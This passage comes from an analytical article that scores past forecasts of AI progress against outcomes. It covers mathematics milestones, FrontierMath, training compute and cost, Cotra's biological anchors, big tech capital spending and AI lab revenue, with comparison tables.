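| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% |
| Manifold | Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | 8.6% |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% |
| Manifold | 2025, before the contest | 45% |
| Manifold | July 2025, after OpenAI's announcement | 93% |

*The XPT figures are for gold by July 2025. Manifold's market ran to the end of 2025.*

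Google DeepMind's silver-medal result in July 2024 moved the Manifold price more than any other event before the gold result. The price rose by 20 points when an online article, later retracted, reported the silver early, and by 30 points on the official announcement. By the following year it had fallen to 45%. The public evidence was mixed. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, points out that the silver had gone to a specialised system, AlphaProof, which solved four of the six problems. The best general-purpose models could solve only two of six on a similar American contest. Christiano had also specified strict terms for the bet, including no partial credit, one final proof per problem and no changes to the system after the problems were released.

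Metaculus is harder to compare with the other sources because its questions had extra conditions. Some time after the silver medal, the median forecast for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2025 to October 2028. A later reading gave August 2026. The forecast for *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, though only 15 people had answered. OpenAI won gold with an unreleased experimental model, so its result settled neither question. Forecasters who expected an open-source winner in mid-2026 may well have expected a private one by mid-2025.

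Luck played a part in the outcome. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. Five was the minimum for a gold medal, so if one more problem had been as hard as the sixth, the same models would have missed gold and the superforecasters' 2.3% would have looked sensible. AI would probably have won gold soon afterwards, since by Cotra's count it solved even the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. But the result by the question's fixed deadline depended on which problems the committee chose, and a near miss would have counted as a no.

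### FrontierMath

The AI Digest survey's forecast for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark appears to have been almost exactly right. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%.

But the 40% mixes answers from before and after o3. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. Three weeks later OpenAI announced o3, and the organisers estimated its score at about 24% because they were unsure how much the company had spent on computing. Binksmith and colleagues report that o3 had already passed the median forecast from before the announcement, so that forecast was below 24% and was too low before 2025 began. The median forecast from after the announcement was slightly above the eventual result. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been one of its worst.

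The other forecast for that date came from much the same community. On Metaculus, 22 people answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, and the estimate was 42.4%. That is also very close, but forecasters could revise it as new results came in.

The forecasts for 2026 were far too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

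LEAP's panelists had a similar problem. In mid-2025, Murphy and colleagues told them that the current best score was 19% and asked what it would be at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. For 2030, the median forecast was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. A quarter of the experts expected 60% or less, and only 23% expected at least 90%. AI passed all of these levels more than four years before the end of 2030.

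That LEAP survey had no question about 2026, but the panel's 2030 medians imply rough figures for that year. If the odds of solving a problem grow at a steady rate from 19% in mid-2025 to the experts' 75% at the end of 2030, the score at the end of 2026 is about 32%. The same calculation gives about 26% for the public. The expert figure matches Todd's forecast, but he describes himself as more bullish than most. The typical expert may therefore have expected slower progress at first than the calculation assumes.

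### Why 40% was right for 2025 and no guide to 2026

Two people with very different views of how fast AI was improving could both have forecast 40% for the end of 2025. The table shows what each would expect a year later if the odds kept growing at the rate their forecast implied.

| Best score they started from | Growth in odds needed to reach 40% | Score a year later at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
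| 2% (before o3) | 33-fold | 96% |
| 24% (with o3) | 2.1-fold | 58% |

Both people would have earned the same excellent score for 2025, but for 2026 the first would have been nearly right and the second far too low. A single accurate forecast near the middle of a benchmark's range is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the trend. Percentages also make the later miss look more sudden than it was.

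Todd attributes his low forecast partly to thinking in percentage points and partly to hedging between the old trend and the new one. His forecast of a rise from 19% to 32% implied that the odds would double in about sixteen months. They rose more than sixtyfold in about fourteen months, so correcting the arithmetic would not have made the forecast accurate unless he had also expected much faster AI progress.

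By late 2025 there were signs that scores could rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. The best single model scored well below that, so there was plenty of room to improve just by reliably solving problems that some model had already solved. Epoch AI thought about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time, after setting aside another 10% for possible errors in the benchmark. A score of 94% less than a year later means newer models also solved most of that 20%.

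A play-money market had produced the closest forecast much earlier. Traders on Manifold's *By when will AI score &gt;= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 16% chance that this would happen in 2025, 41% for 2026 and 26% for 2027. They also gave 2024 a 0.2% chance, which suggests that the prices date from around the end of that year, after o3 was announced. The combined chance of AI reaching 80% by the end of 2026 was 57%, with the median in the autumn of that year. The traders were more accurate than Todd and the LEAP panel, who answered more than half a year later. Because the market was thinly traded and covered a single benchmark, it is better evidence that a good forecast was possible than that play-money traders reliably make them.

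### The Putnam competition and new theorems

The longest-range mathematics forecasts come from the 2016 researcher survey. Levermore lists the median answers.

| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam competitors | 15 years | 35 years | 55 years |
| Prove and generate theorems fit for top journals | 10 years | 50 years | 90 years |

AI seems to have needed about ten years at most, since Todd reports that it had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. On a strict reading, the second task might not count as done, because the survey also required AI to come up with the theorems, and people had posed the open problems.

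The medians were therefore off by decades, but the rest of the distribution was more sensible. The 2016 researchers gave theorem-proving a 10% chance by August 2026, and linear interpolation to their 15-year forecast gives the Putnam about a 7% chance. XPT's experts gave an Olympiad gold medal an 8.6% chance less than three years before it happened. The 2016 researchers gave a similar probability to a far harder achievement ten years ahead.

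Going by the medians, researchers expected AI to succeed at the Putnam before it proved new theorems, but they put the 10% point for new theorems five years earlier than the Putnam's. Perhaps they thought a sudden breakthrough could make research mathematics possible, while the Putnam would require slow, steady progress. The pattern may also come from taking a separate median for each answer, since no single researcher need have held both views.

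### Millennium Prize problems

In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which is about the equations for how fluids flow. Only one of the seven had been solved before, by a human mathematician in 2002.

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 made the least accurate forecast. According to Todd, their median date for solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, almost thirty years away. It took less than two years, a delay ratio of about 0.06.

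LEAP's experts did better with an easier question. They forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, so a solution by a human mathematician with enough help from AI would count. Murphy and colleagues report a median probability of 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. The median for 2030 was 20%, according to a blog post about the panel (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A straight line between the two medians reaches 50% in about 2038, which is twelve years too late but sixteen years earlier than the survey's median.

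The wording and the date each explain part of that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute collected LEAP's answers in August and September 2025, a few weeks after the Olympiad gold medals, which the 2024 respondents could not have known about. Even so, spreading the experts' 20% evenly over the years to 2030 gives AI only about a 4% chance of succeeding by September 2026.

Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, close to the 9% that the same calculation gives for the experts. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That was reasonable in 2025, because a benchmark needs answers that a program can check, which open problems lack.

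More recent evidence barely improved the forecasts. In the summer of 2026, the best forecasters still put the probability for that year at 5%, and OpenAI, despite access to its own unreleased models, had predicted only "very small discoveries".

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who saw this progress coming. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The prediction came true, but Schmidt gave no probability, so it can't be scored against the panel's. Because he was singled out after the event, his success is also weak evidence of how often his other predictions come true.

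LEAP's official scores may be misleading for a while, because under the rules that Murphy and colleagues published, the question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, credibly reports a solution. If the solution involved both people and AI, five specialists would also vote on whether AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without it. Todd thinks that formal validation could take several years. If the institute hasn't reported a solution by the end of 2027, his 7% will earn a Brier score of 0.005, close to perfect. If it has, the same forecast will score 0.86. It makes more sense to judge a forecast about AI's abilities by when AI solved the problem, and by that standard 7% was a poor forecast.

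### The rankings

A fair ranking can include only sources that answered nearly the same question at about the same time. This excludes lab leaders almost entirely, because they gave no probabilities for any of these milestones. It also means the 2016 survey can't be compared with any other source on the Putnam or new theorems.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the Olympiad, as they were on the XPT's other AI benchmarks, and more accurate than the public on FrontierMath. The two Manifold markets were the most accurate sources on their questions, but the FrontierMath market was small, and the accuracy of the Olympiad market's early prices may be partly due to chance. The ranking below first place on FrontierMath in 2026 is also less certain because the LEAP figures are interpolations.

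| Question and outcome | When sources answered | Closest to furthest | No fair place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, reached July 2025 | November 2021 to October 2022 | 1. Manifold (40–58%)<br>2. Yudkowsky (at least 16%)<br>3. XPT experts (8.6%) and Christiano (8%)<br>5. XPT superforecasters (2.3%) | Metaculus, which asked about open-source or public models |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2025: 40.7% | November 2024 to January 2025 | 1. AI Digest respondents after o3<br>2. AI Digest respondents before o3 | Metaculus (42.4%), which could update during the year |
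| FrontierMath in 2026: 94% by September | About December 2024 to August 2025 | 1. Manifold (57% chance of at least 80%)<br>2. Todd (32%) and LEAP experts (about 32%, implied)<br>4. LEAP public (about 26%, implied) | AI Digest respondents, who forecast only 2025 |
| Putnam and new theorems, reached by 2026 | 2016 | No ranking, because only the researcher survey asked | |
| A Millennium Prize problem, solved September 2026 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 1. LEAP experts (20% by 2030) and Todd (7% by the end of 2027)<br>3. 2024 researcher survey (median 2054), on a stricter question | Schmidt and OpenAI, who gave no probability; the forecasters of summer 2026, who answered much later |

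## Forecasts of training compute and training cost

AI got better at mathematics partly because companies trained their models with more computing power, and several of the same sources have also forecast how much computing power training would use. These forecasts are harder to grade than the mathematics forecasts because most of the outcomes are known only from outsiders' estimates.

### Turning operations into dollars

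Forecasters predict either the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the largest training run so far or the cost of that run. Converting one into the other requires a chip speed and a rental price. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

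The figure is much higher if "cost" means the price of buying the chips. To finish the run in 100 days, a company needs about 29,000 chips, which cost about $870 million at $30,000 each. But the company still owns the chips afterwards, so charging their full price to one run overstates its cost. Some totals also include staff, data and the experiments before the final run.

Traders on Manifold's *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* ran into this problem. One put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $60 million. Someone replied by asking whether that covered only computing, since the market also counted salaries and data. Someone also pointed out that Altman had said "over $100 million" without specifying what that included.

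### The XPT's forecasts

XPT participants forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median as $35 million. A companion analysis by Hadshar gives $60 million for the experts, many of whom specialised in risks other than AI.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was $60 million, already above the superforecasters' median more than a year before the deadline. Metaculus later resolved the first year of a similar question at $178 million, five times the superforecasters' figure and three times the experts'.

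The superforecasters' estimate was probably too low even when they submitted it. The question included unreleased models, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before forecasts closed. One team wrote that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had described that spring. Participants couldn't have known what OpenAI had spent, but they could have allowed for expensive, unannounced training runs.

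Forecasters had sensible reasons at the time to expect low costs. Training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and DeepMind's research suggested that there wasn't enough text to train much larger models. Many forecasters therefore took the current cost and raised it modestly. Those with higher forecasts worked backwards from what a large company could afford.

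Their forecasts for 2030 have been less accurate. In *Language models surprised us* (2023), Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper report that both groups expected the most expensive training run by 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $490 million. The conversion above would put the cost at about $690 million. By either estimate, a single run had already cost roughly three to seven times the 2030 forecasts by 2025.

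Debate seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader of Cotra and Piper's article looked up the tournament's full results and found that the experts' estimates started well above the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered their estimates, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Kokotajlo, commenting on the same article, suspected that superforecasters defer to one another too much. The experts may also have deferred to people with better forecasting records, which would usually be reasonable.

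### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra published a model for estimating when someone could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model is called "biological anchors" because it estimated the computing required from biological comparisons, such as with the human brain. It also used forecasts of how much companies would spend, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing required.

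Cotra expected the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion by 2025. If Grok 4 was the most expensive run that year, the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 2. This is a good result for a forecast made five years ahead, and much closer than the superforecasters came when forecasting two years ahead.

Cotra's 2020 forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2025 looks good now, but it would have looked badly wrong in 2022. In the 2020 report, Cotra also considered it quite likely that a run would cost at least $20 million by the end of that year and $80 million by the end of 2021. Published costs were still nearer $10 million in 2022, though Cotra had assumed that the most expensive runs would be secret. After technology shares fell in 2022, Cotra thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was somewhat less likely, but by August 2023 Cotra expected one again.

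Neither price forecast was clearly more accurate, because there is no agreed way to measure the price. Hadshar reports that Cotra, in a 2022 update, expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, while the XPT superforecasters' median implied 7 × 10^17 for 2024. By 2023 Epoch AI's estimate was outside the superforecasters' 90% range and closer to Cotra's figure. But the XPT question asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. At the rental price and speed in the example above, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is almost the same as the superforecasters' median.

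Cotra's large error was about algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI describes as needing less training compute to reach the same level of capability because of better algorithms or data. Cotra expected this compute requirement to halve every two to three and a half years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time for language models, all between six and eight months.

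*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review of the model, puts the forecast efficiency improvement at about 30% a year and the actual improvement at about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the forecast rate and 243-fold at the actual rate, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 65. The spending forecast was off by at most a factor of two.

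The mistake came partly from Cotra's assumption that the computing required for transformative AI would fall more slowly than it had for image-recognition programs, where one study found it had halved every 16 months. Cotra reasoned that researchers can make quick gains on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Astral Codex Ten cites later research that found the opposite pattern, with faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. Using the 16-month halving time unchanged would have cut the five-year error from about 65-fold to 18-fold.

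The XPT superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress. Their forecasts implied that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every 1.6 years, but they covered only image recognition, so Hadshar warns against comparing them directly with Cotra's. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model that had received the least attention.

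The model's output depends heavily on these inputs. In 2020, Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, the same model gives about 2090, mostly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years after 2024. A later version by the researcher Tom Davidson, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives 2030 for AGI with Epoch AI's measurements.

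Some newer forecasts combine physical computing and algorithms into one measure, "effective compute". METR (2025) reports that experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that its growth would become three times as fast by 2029. Neither forecast can be scored yet.

### Extending the trend in cost

Extrapolating a simple trend would have been more accurate than both XPT groups' forecasts. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used data up to July 2022 and estimated that training cost was growing about 3.1-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.3 to 3.6. By the estimates above, cost grew 2.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, which is within that range. This is only a rough check, because it rests on two models and the cost estimates may use different methods.

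In April 2024, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Fortune (2024) that training compute was growing fourfold a year and training cost about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so compute grew close to fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, as Sevilla had said, although part of that period came before he spoke.

AI Prophecy Index also gives fairly good marks to Carl Shulman, a researcher who expected training budgets to keep doubling about every six months. Going by the same two models, compute did double about every six months, but cost doubled only every eight or nine months. AI Prophecy Index may have overrated the forecast by treating growth in compute as growth in budgets.

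Epoch AI's median projection for the hardware cost of the most expensive model in 2030 was $140 billion, excluding salaries. Sevilla called the projection "a naive extrapolation based on historical data", according to Fortune. The median is roughly a thousand times what the XPT groups forecast for the same year. At $140 billion, one training run would cost as much as several of the largest data-centre projects, so the trend may well slow before 2030, but it would have to nearly stop for the XPT forecasts to look reasonable.

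Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators care about such counts because some AI laws apply only to models above a set amount of training compute.

### Metaculus on the largest runs

Metaculus did well on cost. Its community forecast for the first year of *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) had a median of $127.7 million, with the middle half of the forecast between $60 million and $214 million. The result, $178 million, was inside that range. But the question opened in June 2023, after GPT-4's release, so its forecasters had information that the XPT's participants lacked.

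An earlier set of Metaculus forecasts, published in February 2023, was much too low on compute. The site's professional forecasters expected the largest training run by 2025 to take 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and participants in its public tournament expected 6.6 × 10^25. Grok 4 took about 17 times the professionals' figure and nearly 8 times the public's. The professionals' forecast for 2023 was 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what OpenAI had already used for GPT-4. They also underestimated growth, expecting compute to only about double each year.

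In a third question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), the record jumped about tenfold between two resolution dates, from 31,700 petaFLOPS-days (about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP) to 321,000 (about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP). Metaculus has shown the same community median, about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, beside two different results. One version of the page gives a result of 13,500, which would make the median a good forecast, and another gives 321,000, which would make it 19 times too low. The positive score that Metaculus awarded fits the lower result better, but the result is too uncertain to count for or against the site.

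### Amodei and Aschenbrenner

Amodei said in a June 2024 podcast interview that current models cost about $100 million to train and that some in training cost more like $1 billion. He expected training costs to reach $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or maybe 2027.

He was probably early about the $1 billion figure, at least for public models. Grok 4 came out a year later and seems to have cost less. He might have meant the price of the chips, which could easily exceed $1 billion, but his figure of $100 million for existing models looks like the cost of a training run. If costs triple every year from Grok 4's level, a $10 billion run would arrive around the start of 2028 and a $100 billion run in the first half of 2030. Costs may therefore reach his $10 billion figure only slightly late, but they would have to grow much faster to reach $100 billion on time.

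Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also published forecasts in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His table gave the size of the largest training cluster, the group of connected chips a company uses to train a model.

| Year | Chips, counted as Nvidia H100s | Cost of cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts |
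| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The 2024 row was right, since xAI started up a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis that year. It was an easy forecast, because companies had already ordered the chips. The 2026 row looks about right too. In late 2025 Epoch AI, which tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits, expected several American sites to reach a gigawatt during 2026. The 2028 and 2030 rows are a much harder test, because each requires another tenfold increase in two years.

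Aschenbrenner could be right about clusters even if Amodei is wrong about training runs. A company can spend $30 billion on a cluster and use it to run many experiments, train several models and serve millions of customers, without devoting most of the cluster's lifetime to one training run.

### Why the outcomes are only estimates

Since the leading labs stopped publishing training compute, Epoch AI has had to infer it from clues such as the number of chips, the length of the run and the model's performance. In 2026 the largest run it listed was still Grok 4, although companies had since released much stronger models, some of which probably took more compute. Forecasts that were too low may therefore have been further off than they appear, and an undisclosed run in 2025 may have reached the $1 billion that Cotra forecast.

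Prediction markets have the same difficulty. Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced*, which has almost no trading, is a market on whether anyone will disclose or reliably report a training run costing over $1 billion by the end of 2026. An Epoch AI calculation based on a disclosed FLOP count and the market price of chips would qualify. The market could resolve "no" if several labs spend that much but none discloses a FLOP count.

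What counts as a training run has also become less clear. Until about 2024, most training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Labs have since put much more into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. If a lab uses equal compute for both, counting only pretraining halves the total. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to convert compute to dollars reliably, because the model has to write out its attempts, and chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when learning from it. The same number of operations costs four times as much at 10^14 useful FLOP per second as at 4 × 10^14.

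Labs can also improve reasoning models' answers by using more compute after training. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict the size of the largest training run but misjudge how capable models will be.

The table compares the forecasts with the best available estimates of the outcomes. The ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a number above 1 means the forecast was too low. The table compares the XPT's 2024 forecasts with Metaculus' figure of $178 million. It compares the other dollar forecasts for single runs, except Metaculus' own, with the two estimates for Grok 4.

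| Source | Forecast date | Forecast | Outcome or best estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Costliest run reaches $1 billion by 2025 | $490–690 million | 0.5–0.7 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Algorithms improve about 1.3-fold a year | About 3-fold a year | 2.3 for each year |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $178 million | 5.1 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | $60 million by the end of 2024 | $178 million | 3.0 |
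| XPT, both groups | October 2022 | $100–180 million by 2030 | $490–690 million by July 2025 | At least 2.7–6.9 |
| Metaculus professionals | By February 2023 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP by 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 17 |
| Metaculus public tournament | By February 2023 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.6 |
| Metaculus community | June 2023 or later | $127.7 million | $178 million | 1.4 |
| Sevilla, Epoch AI | April 2024 | Compute grows 4-fold a year | About 3.9-fold a year, March 2023 to July 2025 | 1.0 |
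| Amodei | June 2024 | Models then in training cost about $1 billion | $490–690 million | 0.5–0.7 |
| Amodei | June 2024 | $10 billion or $100 billion by about 2027 | Open | |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 1-gigawatt cluster in 2026 | About 1 gigawatt, by Epoch AI's projection | About 1 |

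## Forecasts of capital spending and AI company revenue

Forecasts of capital spending are easier to grade than forecasts of training cost, because the publicly traded companies that own most of the chips report their total capital spending every quarter. Revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are rougher, because most come from press reports.

### What the two measures include

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald, also counts equipment that companies acquire through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. By that count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $416 billion in 2025.

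Some of that money had nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent about $38 billion of its $134.7 billion outside its cloud business, on things like warehouses and satellites, and Google's data centres also run its search engine and YouTube. Epoch AI notes that the companies don't say exactly how much goes into AI. The total also omits some AI spending. When Microsoft rents chips from a smaller cloud company, the rent counts as a running cost, not capital spending. Meta owns only 20% of its Louisiana data centre project, and the construction costs no longer appear in its capital spending.

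Most of the revenue forecasts are for annualised revenue, which is one month's sales times twelve. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached about $30 billion by the end of 2025. Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, puts their total revenue for the calendar year close to $17 billion.

The two largest labs also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only the share it receives (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI.

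### Capital spending forecasts for 2024 to 2026

Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts' consensus implied that capital spending would grow by roughly 20% that year. Spending grew by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. In early 2026, Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reported that the consensus for the year had risen by $127 billion during one earnings season, to $667 billion, which implies that it was about $540 billion beforehand.

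| Year | Wall Street consensus at the start of the year | Companies' first guidance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $186 billion | | $251 billion |
| 2025 | About $301 billion | $320–325 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | About $540 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion, by October guidance |

*The first two consensus figures add 20% to the previous year's total. Microsoft doesn't give guidance for calendar years, so the 2025 guidance includes its figure for the year to June 2025, and the 2026 guidance includes Platformonomics' estimate.*

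The 2026 outcome is nearly settled. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) counts over $515 billion in capital spending by the end of September. To reach the range in the table, the companies need to spend $205–225 billion in the last quarter, about the same as the $210 billion they spent in the third. If spending instead grows by 22%, as it did between the second and third quarters, the year's total will be about $770 billion.

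The consensus was too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in all three years. Multiplying the January 2026 consensus by the average of the two earlier misses would have given a forecast of about $740 billion. In December 2025, when the consensus was $527 billion, Goldman Sachs analysts wrote that spending could be up to $200 billion higher, judging from past investment booms. That gives $727 billion, in the middle of the current guidance, although the analysts presented it as the upper end of what was possible.

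Analysts have repeatedly predicted too early that growth in capital spending would slow. In December 2025 they thought it would fall from 75% a year to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was 84%. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts expect spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay almost flat until 2030. This forecast could be right, since growth has to slow at some point.

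The companies' own guidance was closer. Amazon, Google and Meta, which give calendar-year figures, spent 23% more in 2025 than the midpoint of their first guidance. They now expect to spend 11% more in 2026 than the midpoint of their first guidance for that year. The companies had the advantage of knowing their own orders, and they published their guidance a few weeks after the consensus in the table. Once analysts had seen the 2026 guidance, they raised their forecast to $667 billion, which was higher than the companies' total and closer to the likely outcome. The analysts may have started to allow for the companies' habit of raising their guidance.

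Google, Meta and Amazon have repeatedly raised their capital spending guidance during the year. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) lists Google's guidance for 2025 as $75 billion in February, and Google later raised it to $85 billion and then to $91–93 billion. Meta also raised its range at least twice that year, and Amazon raised its guidance from $105 billion to $125 billion. In April, July and October 2026, the three companies had nine chances in total to change their guidance for the year. They raised it six times and never cut it. Even late guidance can be too low. In October 2024, Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, but it spent $83.9 billion.

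Microsoft is the exception. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) gives its expected 2026 spending as $190 billion in April, but the figure had fallen to $170 billion by October.

### A simple baseline, and the missing panels

A useful baseline assumes that spending will grow as fast as it did the year before. For 2025 this gives $407 billion, 2% below the outcome. For 2026 it gives about $690 billion, closer than either the January consensus or the companies' first guidance. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly spending from 2023 to 2025 and found growth of 72% a year, which would bring the four companies' spending to about $716 billion in 2026.

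But the same baseline would have been far too low for 2024. By Vanguard's figures, spending fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, so continuing the trend would have meant about $149 billion in 2024. Actual spending, by the same figures, was $241 billion. Wall Street analysts did expect growth to resume. The baseline does well once a boom is under way, but it can't predict when one will start or stop.

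Panels offer little to compare with these forecasts. In late 2025 LEAP asked about the electrical capacity of the world's largest data centres rather than dollar amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected capacity to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, while superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. The expert figure implies growth of about 17% a year. That rate is not directly comparable with growth in spending, because capacity accumulates over years and each new generation of chips costs a different amount per watt.

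The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that big technology companies would spend more than $500 billion in 2026, according to the newsletter *AI Forecasting*. The four companies passed that level by September, so his forecast was correct but cautious.

### Whether guidance is a forecast or a plan

A company that says it will spend $200 billion can largely make the figure come true because it sets its own budget. If guidance were only a budget, though, spending would usually come in at or below it, since deliveries and construction often run late. Such shortfalls do happen. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of outside capacity when it cut its figure by $5 billion in October 2026.

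More often, companies spend more than they first said because they raise their budgets during the year. Meta said in October 2025 that its computing needs had grown, "including versus our own expectations last quarter", as Platformonomics reports. Spending guidance therefore includes a forecast of how much computing the company will need, and those forecasts have been too low.

Companies might also make their first forecasts low on purpose. Microsoft's and Meta's shares both fell in October 2025 after they told investors to expect higher spending, which gives companies some reason to announce an increase in stages. But it seems more likely that Microsoft changed its plans, because it gave up large data centre leases that it probably would have kept if it had expected to need them. It also slowed construction in late 2024 and told investors that spending growth would slow in the fiscal year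 starting in July 2025. By October 2025 it expected spending growth to speed up.

Company guidance is the best source for next year's spending, but its accuracy is weak evidence of foresight about AI. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments by the end of September 2026, so part of its 2027 guidance will describe contracts it has already signed.

### Revenue at the end of 2025

The AI Digest respondents, who forecast most benchmarks well, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

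The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI portion dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the miss in dollars. The rest came from underestimating revenue growth, which was actually about 4.8-fold.

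Some respondents may have mistakenly forecast revenue for the full year instead of annualised revenue. Cotra, who predicted $17 billion, misread the question this way but then realised that the forecast had probably come from multiplying the survey's starting figure. That figure was annualised, so the misreading probably made no difference. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

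Respondents were also overconfident. Their 80% ranges contained the result in only 64 of 111 cases (57.7%), when good calibration would have produced about 89. This was the lowest coverage of any question in the survey. However, all the ranges were for the same outcome, so the misses all came from one surprising year.

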